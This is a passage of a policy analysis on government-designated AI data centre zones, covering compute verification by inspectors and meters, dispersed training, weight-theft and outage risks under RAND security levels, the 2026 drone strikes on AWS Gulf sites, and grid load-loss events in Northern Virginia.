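Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors. Only one would also gather chips into monitored facilities, which makes it the closest of the eight to a zone. That proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), calls for continuous verification at declared clusters through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and features built into the chips. Where these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic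 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

The treaty aims to stop a whole class of AI development, which is far more than a government trying to attract data centres is likely to want. Its methods could still be useful for modest purposes, such as checking how many chips a tenant has. Monitoring the gates is probably the easiest place to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras are likely to be enough if inspectors can share them. A resident inspector could record every shipment of chips in or out, which is much easier than reconstructing a site's stock years later.

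A lease could also require electricity meters that the tenant doesn't control. An H100 and the equipment around it draw roughly 1 kW, so a site with 100,000 H100s should draw about 100 MW at full load. A steady 130 MW would suggest unregistered chips or unusually inefficient equipment. The expected figure is less certain when a building holds several generations of chips, so meter readings would be most informative alongside an inventory.

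A lease that distinguishes training from inference would be harder to write. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the links between chips, since large training runs need fast ones. But developers could then no longer switch a site freely between training and inference. That would be a large concession, and a firm would want a lot of early power in return.

Meters inside the chips would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for them to become widespread enough. If the work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are weak evidence if the owner wants to cheat. A lease signed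 now could require delivery logs and power data from the start, and reserve the government's right to install better devices later.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests random checks of chips or racks at only the largest clusters, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. This would limit inspectors' exposure to trade secrets and spare them from examining every rack. If an operator has tampered with 1% of the racks, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The sample barely has to grow with the site, so 10,000 racks in one place are not much harder to check than 1,000. Spreading those 10,000 racks across 20 sites would require a similar number of checks but many more journeys. If the operator had tampered with only 0.1% of the racks, however, inspectors would need to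 check about 3,000 for the same chance of finding one.

A zone also gives the landlord a way to act on what inspectors find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. As with IFP's security conditions, the threat of a shutdown is believable only if the government is willing to idle that much hardware.

These measures apply only to firms that come to the zone. Heim and colleagues warn that strict oversight in one country may push AI work to more lenient ones, and a strict zone could likewise push work to the next county. The government could require the same meters and inspections at every large data centre, which would be fairer and harder to avoid. But it would then be regulating by size, and the zone would be useful mainly for testing the equipment first.

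### Training across distant sites

Inspecting a zone reveals less if the developer trains each model in several places. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company announcement from November 2025, describes a dedicated fibre network that already lets its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta work together on one training job. Microsoft says it had to spread the work out because of land and power. An inspector who counted every chip in Atlanta would have seen only part of the cluster.

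Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. Each site is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The main obstacle is that the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model.

- The run would take about 100 days and process its data in 1.8 million batches, at roughly 4.8 seconds each.
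- After each batch, the sites would need about 0.22 seconds to exchange their results.
- The exchange would add less than 5% to the training time, or at most five days.
- The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates from published research to assume 1.1 billion tokens (small pieces of text) per batch, whereas DeepSeek's V3 model used at most 63 million. A batch of 63 million tokens would take only about 0.27 seconds to process, so a 0.22-second exchange would add about 80% to the training time unless the two steps overlapped. The estimate shows that distance need not be a barrier, but not that every kind of training can be spread out with so little delay.

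Google has been working on the same problem by having each site train separately for a while before sharing what it has learned, so that the sites communicate less. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In simulations with eight data centres, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. The model is small by frontier standards and the results are Google's own. But if the method also works at much larger scale, inspectors couldn't rely on special fibre links to identify which sites were working together.

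Satellites could still find dispersed sites. The smallest site in Epoch's 10 GW plan has 300 MW, 30 times the smallest size they can reliably detect. Epoch expects developers to prefer a single large campus, because it is simpler to run, and to spread out when they can't find enough power in one place. This suggests that zones could play a limited role in preventing dispersal, because a zone that could supply several gigawatts would remove one of the main reasons for it.

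Training over the internet, on computers belonging to many people, would be much harder to inspect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats it as a separate problem from a large firm linking its own clusters, because nobody controls the whole of an internet run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but Epoch doubts these projects can gather enough hardware to catch up this decade.

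For the next few years, then, the more likely problem is a developer with several very large sites, only some of them in a zone. If the 23 sites in Epoch's example were in 23 separate regions, the inspection team from the earlier calculation would need 184 days to visit them all. The developer's own records would cover the whole run. A lease could require the tenant to disclose from those records every other site that took part in a job, but that is in effect a duty on the developer, and it would make more sense to apply it to developers outside the zone as well.

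### Who does the inspecting, and who hears about it

An agency that has spent years attracting tenants to a zone may be reluctant to report that one of them has broken its lease. The zone's jobs, rental income and perhaps a minister's reputation could depend on that tenant staying. This is especially a risk with a few very large sites, where one firm's departure might empty most of the zone. Resident inspectors may also grow close to the people they see every day.

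The US Minerals Management Service leased offshore oil and gas areas, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the government split these jobs between separate bodies. A zone could separate recruitment from inspection from the start. One agency would recruit tenants, and another, with its own budget and staff who rotate between sites, would inspect them, so that nobody would sign an inspection report on an investment they had promised. Inspectors could still face political pressure from above, and evidence on who had access to ministers over Britain's AI Growth Zones bears on how strong that pressure might be.

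Regulatory capture is also possible at dispersed sites, since a county with one large data centre may depend on it even more than a national zone agency depends on any single tenant. But with clustering, one captured inspectorate could miss problems at many sites at once.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the security measures that protect a site also keep out people who might notice something wrong. IFP's proposal to classify some projects would make this worse, and nuclear sites have long had the same conflict. Inspection also creates security risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information and centralise power, and Sastry and colleagues list similar risks for compute governance in general. An inspector with access to every developer in a zone would be an attractive recruit for a foreign intelligence service.

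The usual reply is that cleared inspectors could see the racks and logs, while the public could see the number of inspections, the breaches found, and the site's power and water use. That would be reasonable if the government actually published the public information, and a lease could set dates for publication. Staff would also need a safe way to report problems. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, confidential whistleblower programmes, which would protect model weights but require citizens to trust whoever received the complaints.

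Researchers could estimate the emissions of a large gas plant at a classified site without permission to visit, because NASA publishes the data from its TEMPO satellite instrument, but they would have no comparable way to find out what was being trained there.

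## Theft and disruption: how risk changes when sites are clustered

Clustering affects the risks of theft and disruption differently. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a developer is safer from theft if few places hold them. When an attack, accident or power failure disrupts a site, the damage is smaller if other sites can take over the work.

A developer can also recover from disruption more easily than from theft. A site that loses power can usually restart, although a destroyed one might take years to replace. Stolen weights can't be recalled. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

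### Why extra copies raise the risk of theft

Suppose any site holding a model's weights has a 2% chance each year of having them stolen. If five sites each hold a copy and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%.

One badly protected copy can greatly increase the total risk. If the fifth site is a neglected test facility with a 10% chance of a breach, the total rises to 17%. RAND gives no figures but also warns that a less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection. It treats keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other defences.

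The 2% and the assumption of independence are both illustrative. A developer's sites probably run much of the same software and give the same remote staff access. If these shared weaknesses account for 1.5 points of the 2%, and the site itself for 0.5, then five sites have a 3.9% chance of theft (1 − 0.985 × 0.995^5). Keeping the weights at one site would then reduce the risk by about two points, instead of the almost eight it would if the risks were independent.

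A developer can limit where it stores copies of its model weights without being in a zone, for example by keeping them all in one building in Iowa. If five buildings in a zone each hold the weights, then even if they share a fence, there are still five places the weights could be stolen from.

### Spare sites and shared failures

Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of going out of service in any year. A developer with one site then has a 2% chance of losing all its capacity. If it splits that capacity evenly over five sites that fail independently, it still loses 2% on average, but the chance of losing all five in the same year falls to 0.02^5, or about three in a billion. The chance of losing at least one site, and with it a fifth or more of capacity, rises to 9.6%.

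Spreading computing across several sites suits inference better than training. If one of five sites fails, the other four can still answer queries, but a training run that needs all five has to stop or shrink. Developers save a run's progress regularly, so they would mostly lose time. However, the saved files contain the model's weights, so they need the same protection as the finished model.

The five sites may also fail together through a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several sites because they share a location, a grid or a supplier. The table adds a 1% yearly chance that an event such as a storm or a grid collapse disables every site in a region.

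| Layout | Average capacity lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Five sites in one region | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Five sites in five regions | 3.0% | About 2 in 100 million |

Spare sites in the same region still cut the chance of a total loss by two-thirds, but even a hundred of them couldn't bring that chance below 1%. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, accordingly describes spreading important systems over data centres in the same region or hundreds of miles apart.

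The figure for five regions is too low, because even distant sites can share a cause of failure. A 0.1% chance of a fault that hits all five, perhaps in their common software, would raise the figure from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. Distant sites can also depend on the same power grid. According to the American Security Project, the grid operator PJM, which serves both Pennsylvania and Virginia, failed in December 2025 to secure enough supply for 2027 and 2028. It was about 6.6 GW short of the reserve it needs for reliability. Sites on opposite sides of its territory could face the same shortage during a heatwave.

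Spare capacity is also expensive. The American Security Project says full fault tolerance means duplicating the whole system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. For the cluster of 100,000 H100s priced earlier, a duplicate would cost another $4.5 billion. Five sites of 25,000 chips each would cost $1.1 billion more than the single cluster, and the developer could lose any one of them and still have 100,000 chips. A firm also can't count on renting a replacement after a failure, because only about 1% of data centre capacity is available.

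### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They defined a security level (SL) for each class and listed the minimum measures a system would probably need to reach it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection |
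|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guarded buildings; monitoring of weight copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Central control of weights; regular sweeps for intruders and devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
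| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a failure in one doesn't expose the weights. It describes the lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

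The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A site's level is therefore a rough expert judgement about which attackers it could stop, and is least reliable for the attackers governments worry about most.

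RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. SL5 would also make disruption harder to deal with, because it puts security so far ahead of availability that engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

### How far developers and data centres meet them

No developer is known to have published an independent audit against RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says companies don't state their levels publicly. She says some researchers still keep model weights on their own laptops, but she expects companies to increasingly confine the weights to data centres.

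Outside estimates mostly fall between SL2 and SL3. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is not enough against states. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gives lower estimates. It reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which it considers credible, and guesses that OpenAI was slightly higher, although OpenAI didn't say which attackers it could stop. xAI (now SpaceXAI) claimed to be secure against motivated non-state attackers, which the post considers very implausible. These are all informed guesses, and even the higher estimate is below SL4.

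*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) found that policymakers had mostly treated AI data centres like any others, without separate security requirements. The American Security Project reported in June 2026 that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, although cloud sites that host federal systems must meet federal physical security standards.

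NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, on 27 July and took comments until 25 September. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the White House's call for high-security standards, analyses threats and gaps, and proposes basic solutions. It can't be used to judge how secure sites are until NIST finishes it and someone inspects the sites against it.

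A standard would also need someone to enforce it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and compared four approaches for AI. They rated only mandatory government standards "high" for the security they achieve. They rated a scheme for developers that want federal business "medium", because firms can stay out and strict terms may drive them away. A voluntary zone would have the same weakness.

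*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft, is the most detailed plan for SL5. The task force behind it has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. A government that approves a site today without those measures may therefore rule out SL5 there for years.

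### Which protections depend on the place

Guards, walls and alarms are the security measures that depend most on a site's location. The SL5 draft requires continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and double-door entrances, for any area with network access to protected information. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material. One guard force could cover several neighbouring buildings in that time, but not sites in different states.

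Staff screening depends partly on location. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two people with the highest private clearance in a secured area whenever anyone is there. Staffing one area around the clock would take 336 hours a week, or about nine full-time people before holidays. Five separate areas would need about 42, though neighbouring buildings could share reserve staff and a vetting office. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is good enough against the strongest attackers, and suggest that the government may have to help. The government could do that anywhere, but a zone would give it fewer places to cover.

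Data centres depend on outside power and water supplies. A zone can justify a second transmission line or a reserve power plant that one small site couldn't afford. But if every building depends on the same substation or water utility, a single failure there could disrupt them all. The American Security Project says most water systems serving large data centre clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff. A zone's security plan would have to include those utilities, even though they are outside its fence.

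Other weaknesses stay the same wherever the building is:

- Software access: someone who can legitimately reach the weights over a network doesn't have to be in the building, so their permissions matter more than the fence.
- Remote staff: the SL5 draft allows for offices in places such as San Francisco on the protected network, but applies the same physical rules to them as to the data centre.
- Suppliers: IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. Moving the building doesn't change who made its parts.
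- Know-how: RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that useful research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of them in a short conversation. Guarding a data centre does little to prevent this if the researchers work elsewhere.

### Shared defences and larger prizes

Clustered sites can share the cost of guards, staff screening and air defence. The usual objection is that a more valuable target attracts stronger attackers. Which effect is larger depends on the type of threat and on how many developers share the site.

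The budget argument is much stronger for a single developer worried about theft. Each copy of the weights is worth the same to a thief, so keeping copies at five sites creates five equally valuable targets, each with only a fifth of the security budget. Suppose each of the five sites has a 2% risk of being breached, and spending the whole budget on one site would cut its risk to 1%. The risk of at least one breach across the five sites would be 9.6%, so the single site would be the worse choice only if its risk rose nearly tenfold.

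The larger prize matters more when a zone brings together developers that would otherwise have separate sites. Suppose there are five of them with one model each. At separate sites with a 2% breach risk, thieves would take an average of 0.1 models a year. In a shared zone where one breach exposes all five models, the outcome depends on how strongly the prize attracts attackers:

- At a 1% breach risk, the average is 0.05 models a year, so the zone is better.
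- At 2% it is 0.1, and the shared budget has gained nothing.
- At 4% it is 0.2, twice as many as at separate sites.

RAND's scale shows why the risk could rise that much. The leading state hackers can run standard operations more than 100 times a year, but even the most capable countries mount only a handful of top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to the work of 1,000 people over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A zone that holds every leading model might well be among the few targets worth such an effort.

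A single frontier AI site may already be valuable enough to attract state attackers, even outside a cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that these data centres hold an "unprecedented concentration of value", so their owners must plan for state attackers and sophisticated insiders. If so, leading developers would gain more from sharing defences than they would lose from the extra attention a cluster attracts. A smaller developer could be worse off next to them, because it would be exposed to attackers who might otherwise have ignored it. Giving each tenant separate buildings, networks and staff would limit the damage from an attack, but would also reduce the savings from sharing a site.

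The more capacity is in one place, the more an attacker gains by disrupting it. Air defence has been a realistic budget item since Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, and some military bases may already have it. Suppose a government can afford one system, which cuts the chance of losing whatever it protects from 2% to 0.5% a year.

- If all the capacity is in one cluster, the average loss is 0.5%.
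- If it is spread over five distant sites, the system protects only one of them, and the average loss is (0.5% + 4 × 2%) ÷ 5 = 1.7%.

The cluster loses less capacity on average unless its size makes a successful attack more than 3.4 times as likely. But it has a 0.5% chance of losing everything, while the five separate sites have almost none. A firm that wants to keep its average losses down might choose the cluster. A government that can't tolerate losing all its AI services at once should prefer the separate sites, even though it would lose more capacity on average.

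### Designs for each danger

A sensitive model appears safest from theft when it is kept in one strongly protected building, with few people and programs able to reach the weights. Disruption would probably do less damage if compute were spread across several regions with different grids and suppliers, with enough spare capacity to replace any one site. These goals conflict because a spare site can take over at once only if it already has the weights, which means storing them in more than one place.

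If each site independently has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of an outage, keeping a second copy at a site in another region raises the chance of theft from 2% to just under 4% and lowers the chance of losing everything from 2% to 0.04%. Both changes are 1.96 percentage points, so the second site is worthwhile only if a total outage would be worse than a theft. A third site adds another 1.9 points of theft risk but removes less than 0.04 points of outage risk, so it is worthwhile only if a total outage would be more than 49 times as bad as a theft.

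Counting only total outages leaves out partial ones. A firm with two sites loses half its capacity when one fails, and needs much more spare hardware to cover that loss than a firm with five. One site is probably still right for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but several sites make more sense for a less dangerous model that hospitals or emergency services rely on.

A developer can reduce the conflict between preventing theft and withstanding disruption by storing an encrypted backup in another region and keeping the keys elsewhere. The backup site would take longer to start, but a thief who copied the file couldn't use it without the keys. The developer could also serve customers with less sensitive models from many sites and keep its most capable model in one. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to become more valuable for developers' own research than for serving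 customers, which would make this restriction less of a sacrifice.

Training is harder to reconcile with security. The SL5 draft confines each "weight enclave", the isolated area where systems can use the weights directly, to one facility and limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that these restrictions could make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites.

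A link fast enough for training is also fast enough for stealing a model's weights. Google's low-communication method, described earlier, needed 0.84 gigabits a second in simulations. At that speed, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in a little over five hours. Making the theft take a year would require limiting the link to about 0.5 megabits a second, more than 1,600 times slower. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would harm legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues treat the security of long-distance links as an open question, so they may yet relax the rule.

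If the rule stays, a developer that wants SL5 will need a single site large enough to train its whole model. Few places can supply several gigawatts, so the rule would make large zones more attractive. It would also make each developer more dependent on one grid connection. A government could limit the national risk by creating several zones on separate grids and spreading developers among them. Each developer could still keep its most sensitive weights in one building, with an encrypted backup in another zone. If the building failed, the developer might be out of service for days or weeks while it moved, but its competitors in the other zones could keep running.

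## Attacks and outages at clustered data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Reuters called the strike in the United Arab Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

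AWS splits each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of one or more data centres. These are unrelated to zones that a government designates. A customer who keeps copies in two availability zones should be able to keep working if one fails.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions

On 1 March, AWS reported that "objects" had hit a UAE data centre and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that the fire department cut power to the building and its generators while fighting the fire. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly struck two UAE facilities and that another had come down near one in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

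The table is based on AWS's statements as reported in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) and *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story published by The Times of Israel.

| Date | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Two of three availability zones significantly impaired | One availability zone damaged |
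| April | Disruption continues | A second availability zone fails, which takes the whole region offline |
| 15 September | AWS can't recover data held only in one availability zone; work continues on the other two | AWS can't recover any data held only in the region |
| Next update promised | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

The disruption had lasted more than six months when AWS said some of the data was permanently lost. It affected banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to the newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

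Separate facilities protected customers only partly, depending on where they kept their copies:

- Customers with data only in the worst-hit UAE availability zone lost it.
- Customers with data in the other two UAE availability zones were still waiting in September to learn how much AWS could restore.
- Customers with copies in several Bahrain availability zones had some protection in March, but lost their data in April if they hadn't moved it.
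- Customers with a copy in another AWS region could restart from there.

In Bahrain, the separation between availability zones mainly gave customers time to move. AWS told them to do so after the first zone failed, and it says most had moved before the second failed in April. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

Slow repairs help explain why spare buildings weren't enough. At the 2% yearly risk of an outage assumed earlier, two independent data centres have a 0.04% chance of both failing in the same year. If repairs take a day, the outages overlap in about 0.5% of those cases, so the chance of losing both at once is about 2 in a million. If repairs take six months, the outages overlap in 75% of cases, and the chance rises to about 300 in a million, more than 100 times higher. An attacker who can come back for the second building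 would raise it further.

Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American forces, and data centres scattered around the UAE would have been exposed to the same war, so the strikes don't show that clustering attracted the drones. They do show that one conflict can disable several sites in a region, though a single campaign is too little evidence to estimate how often that will happen.

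The damaged sites served cloud customers, and no report says that any of them trained a frontier model. The closest connection is that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. A frontier developer might find recovery harder than a bank did, because a bank can move its software to ordinary servers in another region, while a developer that lost 100,000 AI chips would struggle to rent as many elsewhere. If the developer had backed up the weights, it would still have its model but might be unable to resume training for months.

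### How companies and governments responded

The UAE is reconsidering the layout of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single 26-square-kilometre site (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The first phase would go ahead at the original site, with some added protection. G42, the Emirati firm leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

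Officials are also considering:

- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam drones;
- blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling;
- underground buildings, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

Dispersing the data centres would reduce the loss from any one successful strike but make air defence more expensive. It would help less against a long campaign of strikes, because every site would still be in the UAE. Reuters couldn't determine what the changes would cost or how close the government was to a decision.

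The first phase is also close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. A data centre near a military base may benefit from the base's air defences, but it may also be near an existing target. The data centre's location wasn't publicly known until April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of where they said it was.

Oracle has since become reluctant to say where all its data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia are. An executive said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company didn't want "bad actors" to work out the locations. Secrecy may help hide small buildings, but it probably won't hide a large AI site from a state with access to satellite images. It could also make it harder for residents to find out what is being built near them.

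Oracle's customers are also asking about "digital embassies", in which a provider could move a country's data and services abroad in an emergency while that country kept legal control over them. This would help with backups, because a government or bank may not be free to store its data in another country. The Oracle executive said the arrangement was already feasible, but that banks and some other customers would need regulatory approval. To be much use, that approval would have to come before an attack.

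Dr Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, wants protection to extend to substations, cable routes, undersea links and every supplier with remote access (Gulf News, *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI*). His remarks suggest a practical test for the dispersed campus, which is whether an attacker could disable several of the new sites without hitting any of the data centres.

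Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the strikes and a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). That could change, because in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and firms that supply money, land or energy to AI companies aiding attacks on Iran. A government that offers any of these to attract data centres could become a target.

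### When data centres leave the grid together

On 10 July 2024, many data centres in Northern Virginia stopped drawing power from the grid at almost the same time after an ordinary fault. Nobody had attacked them, and the grid's protection had worked. In its review of the event, *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, warns operators that data centres can disconnect in large numbers after such a fault.

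The event began on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Power Magazine gives the sequence from NERC's review:

1. The line had six brief faults, and the grid's equipment cleared each one in 42 to 66 milliseconds.
2. During the faults, voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of its normal level.
3. The data centres' own protective equipment responded by disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand.
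4. With less demand on the system, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, so operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it.

Most of the lasting drop in load, about 1,260 MW, came at the third voltage dip, and that load didn't return for hours. In a NERC presentation, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) calls the design behind this "3 strikes you're out". The equipment tolerates one or two dips, but after a third it keeps the data centre on backup power in case the grid is unreliable. This is sensible for one building, but when many neighbouring buildings use similar settings, one faulty line can cause them all to disconnect from the grid at once.

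The data centres' customers may have noticed nothing, because the buildings had backup power, but everyone else on the grid was at risk. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not of this much demand, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. If voltage or frequency rises too far, other equipment can also disconnect, and the problem can spread.

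PJM, the regional grid operator, reports a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in the same utility's territory on 17 February 2025, and one on 22 July that was the largest it had experienced. Power Magazine reports a loss of 3 GW, apparently in the same July event. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes; the standards allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of its operating committee, said the fault was normal and the data centres were disconnecting too early.

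Three large events in one utility's area since July 2024 suggest a recurring problem. They don't show how much clustering contributes to it, because nobody has published a comparable count for areas where data centres are further apart. Clustering is a plausible cause because a voltage dip is deepest near the fault, so a fault on a single line in Virginia could hardly have affected all of these data centres if they had been spread across ten states.

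But spreading out sites helps less as each one grows. Colossus 2's computing hardware alone can draw about 1,250 MW, so one campus could now cause a loss almost as large as the one in July 2024. A 5 GW zone could cause a loss more than three times as large as the July 2024 one. Northern Virginia became a cluster without being designated an AI zone, so its record is evidence about concentration in general, not about the effect of designating zones.

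### The rules that followed

In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending better practices for connecting large loads. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for this. On 4 May 2026, NERC followed up with its strongest type of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It set out seven essential actions for grid companies, which had until 3 August to answer 33 questions about them.

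The alert requires nothing of data centres directly, because NERC doesn't yet register them as entities that must follow its standards. NERC has proposed registering some large computing sites, and took comments until 15 May on which ones to include, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Until such a rule takes effect, a grid company must use a data centre's connection terms to get it to change its settings.

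Planning studies hadn't predicted the earlier losses, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Better models and measurements are therefore a reasonable place to start, but they won't keep a data centre connected unless someone also changes its protective equipment. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that these events happen in seconds and leave operators little or no time to react.

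Texas has moved towards a more direct solution. In slides from a NERC (2026) conference in February, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, set out proposed "ride-through" requirements that would make large computing sites stay connected during brief disturbances. ERCOT had about 5,700 MW of large loads in operation, and another 17,200 MW had passed its planning studies. Designing the second group to meet these requirements will be much easier than refitting the sites after they open.

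The government could do the same in a designated zone by making ride-through equipment a condition of building there and testing it before supplying full power, as it might with the security measures that IFP proposes. This condition should be easier to enforce than most, because the grid operator could see from its own meters whether a site had stayed connected.

### Software that a whole region shares

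Sites can also fail together without physical damage. In October 2025, a software error caused a major outage in AWS's US-East region in Northern Virginia. Two automated processes that maintain internet addresses fell out of sync and left a central database service with an empty address record. Programs couldn't find the database, even though the computers that held it were intact, and apps such as Snapchat stopped working far from Virginia. Amazon corrected the record within a few hours, but other services that relied on the database took most of the day to recover.

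Extra buildings in the region couldn't have prevented this, because every building relied on the same address record. The Gulf strikes also involved a shared dependence. By September, AWS was repairing infrastructure that the whole region used, as well as the UAE's availability zones.

The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. The software error affected users over a wider area than the drones did, but engineers could fix it in hours, while AWS is still replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE. A developer that spreads its data centres over separate grids would still need to update shared control software one site at a time, because separate grids don't protect against a bad update.

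### Forecasting stress on regional grids

The losses in Virginia unfolded in seconds. Chen and colleagues study a slower problem, whether regional power systems can support the data centres that large firms seem likely to build by 2030. They cover Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple, and their method has four steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, predicts where each firm will expand, and gives more weight to places that its source documents discuss in a positive tone.
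2. The researchers assume that electricity use at existing data centres grows by 10% a year. For new AI demand they use growth rates of 15%, 25% and 35%.
3. They assign the new AI demand to regions using the language model's predictions. They assign the rest according to how many data centres each firm already has in a region.
4. They divide each region's data centre demand by its projected generation capacity to get a "Power Stress Index".

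A value above 0.25 means a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times, and a value above 0.40 indicates extreme concentration. Ireland's value is nearly 0.5 and Oregon's is above 0.25. Virginia, Nebraska and Washington are between 0.20 and 0.30, while Texas, Japan and Australia are below 0.10.

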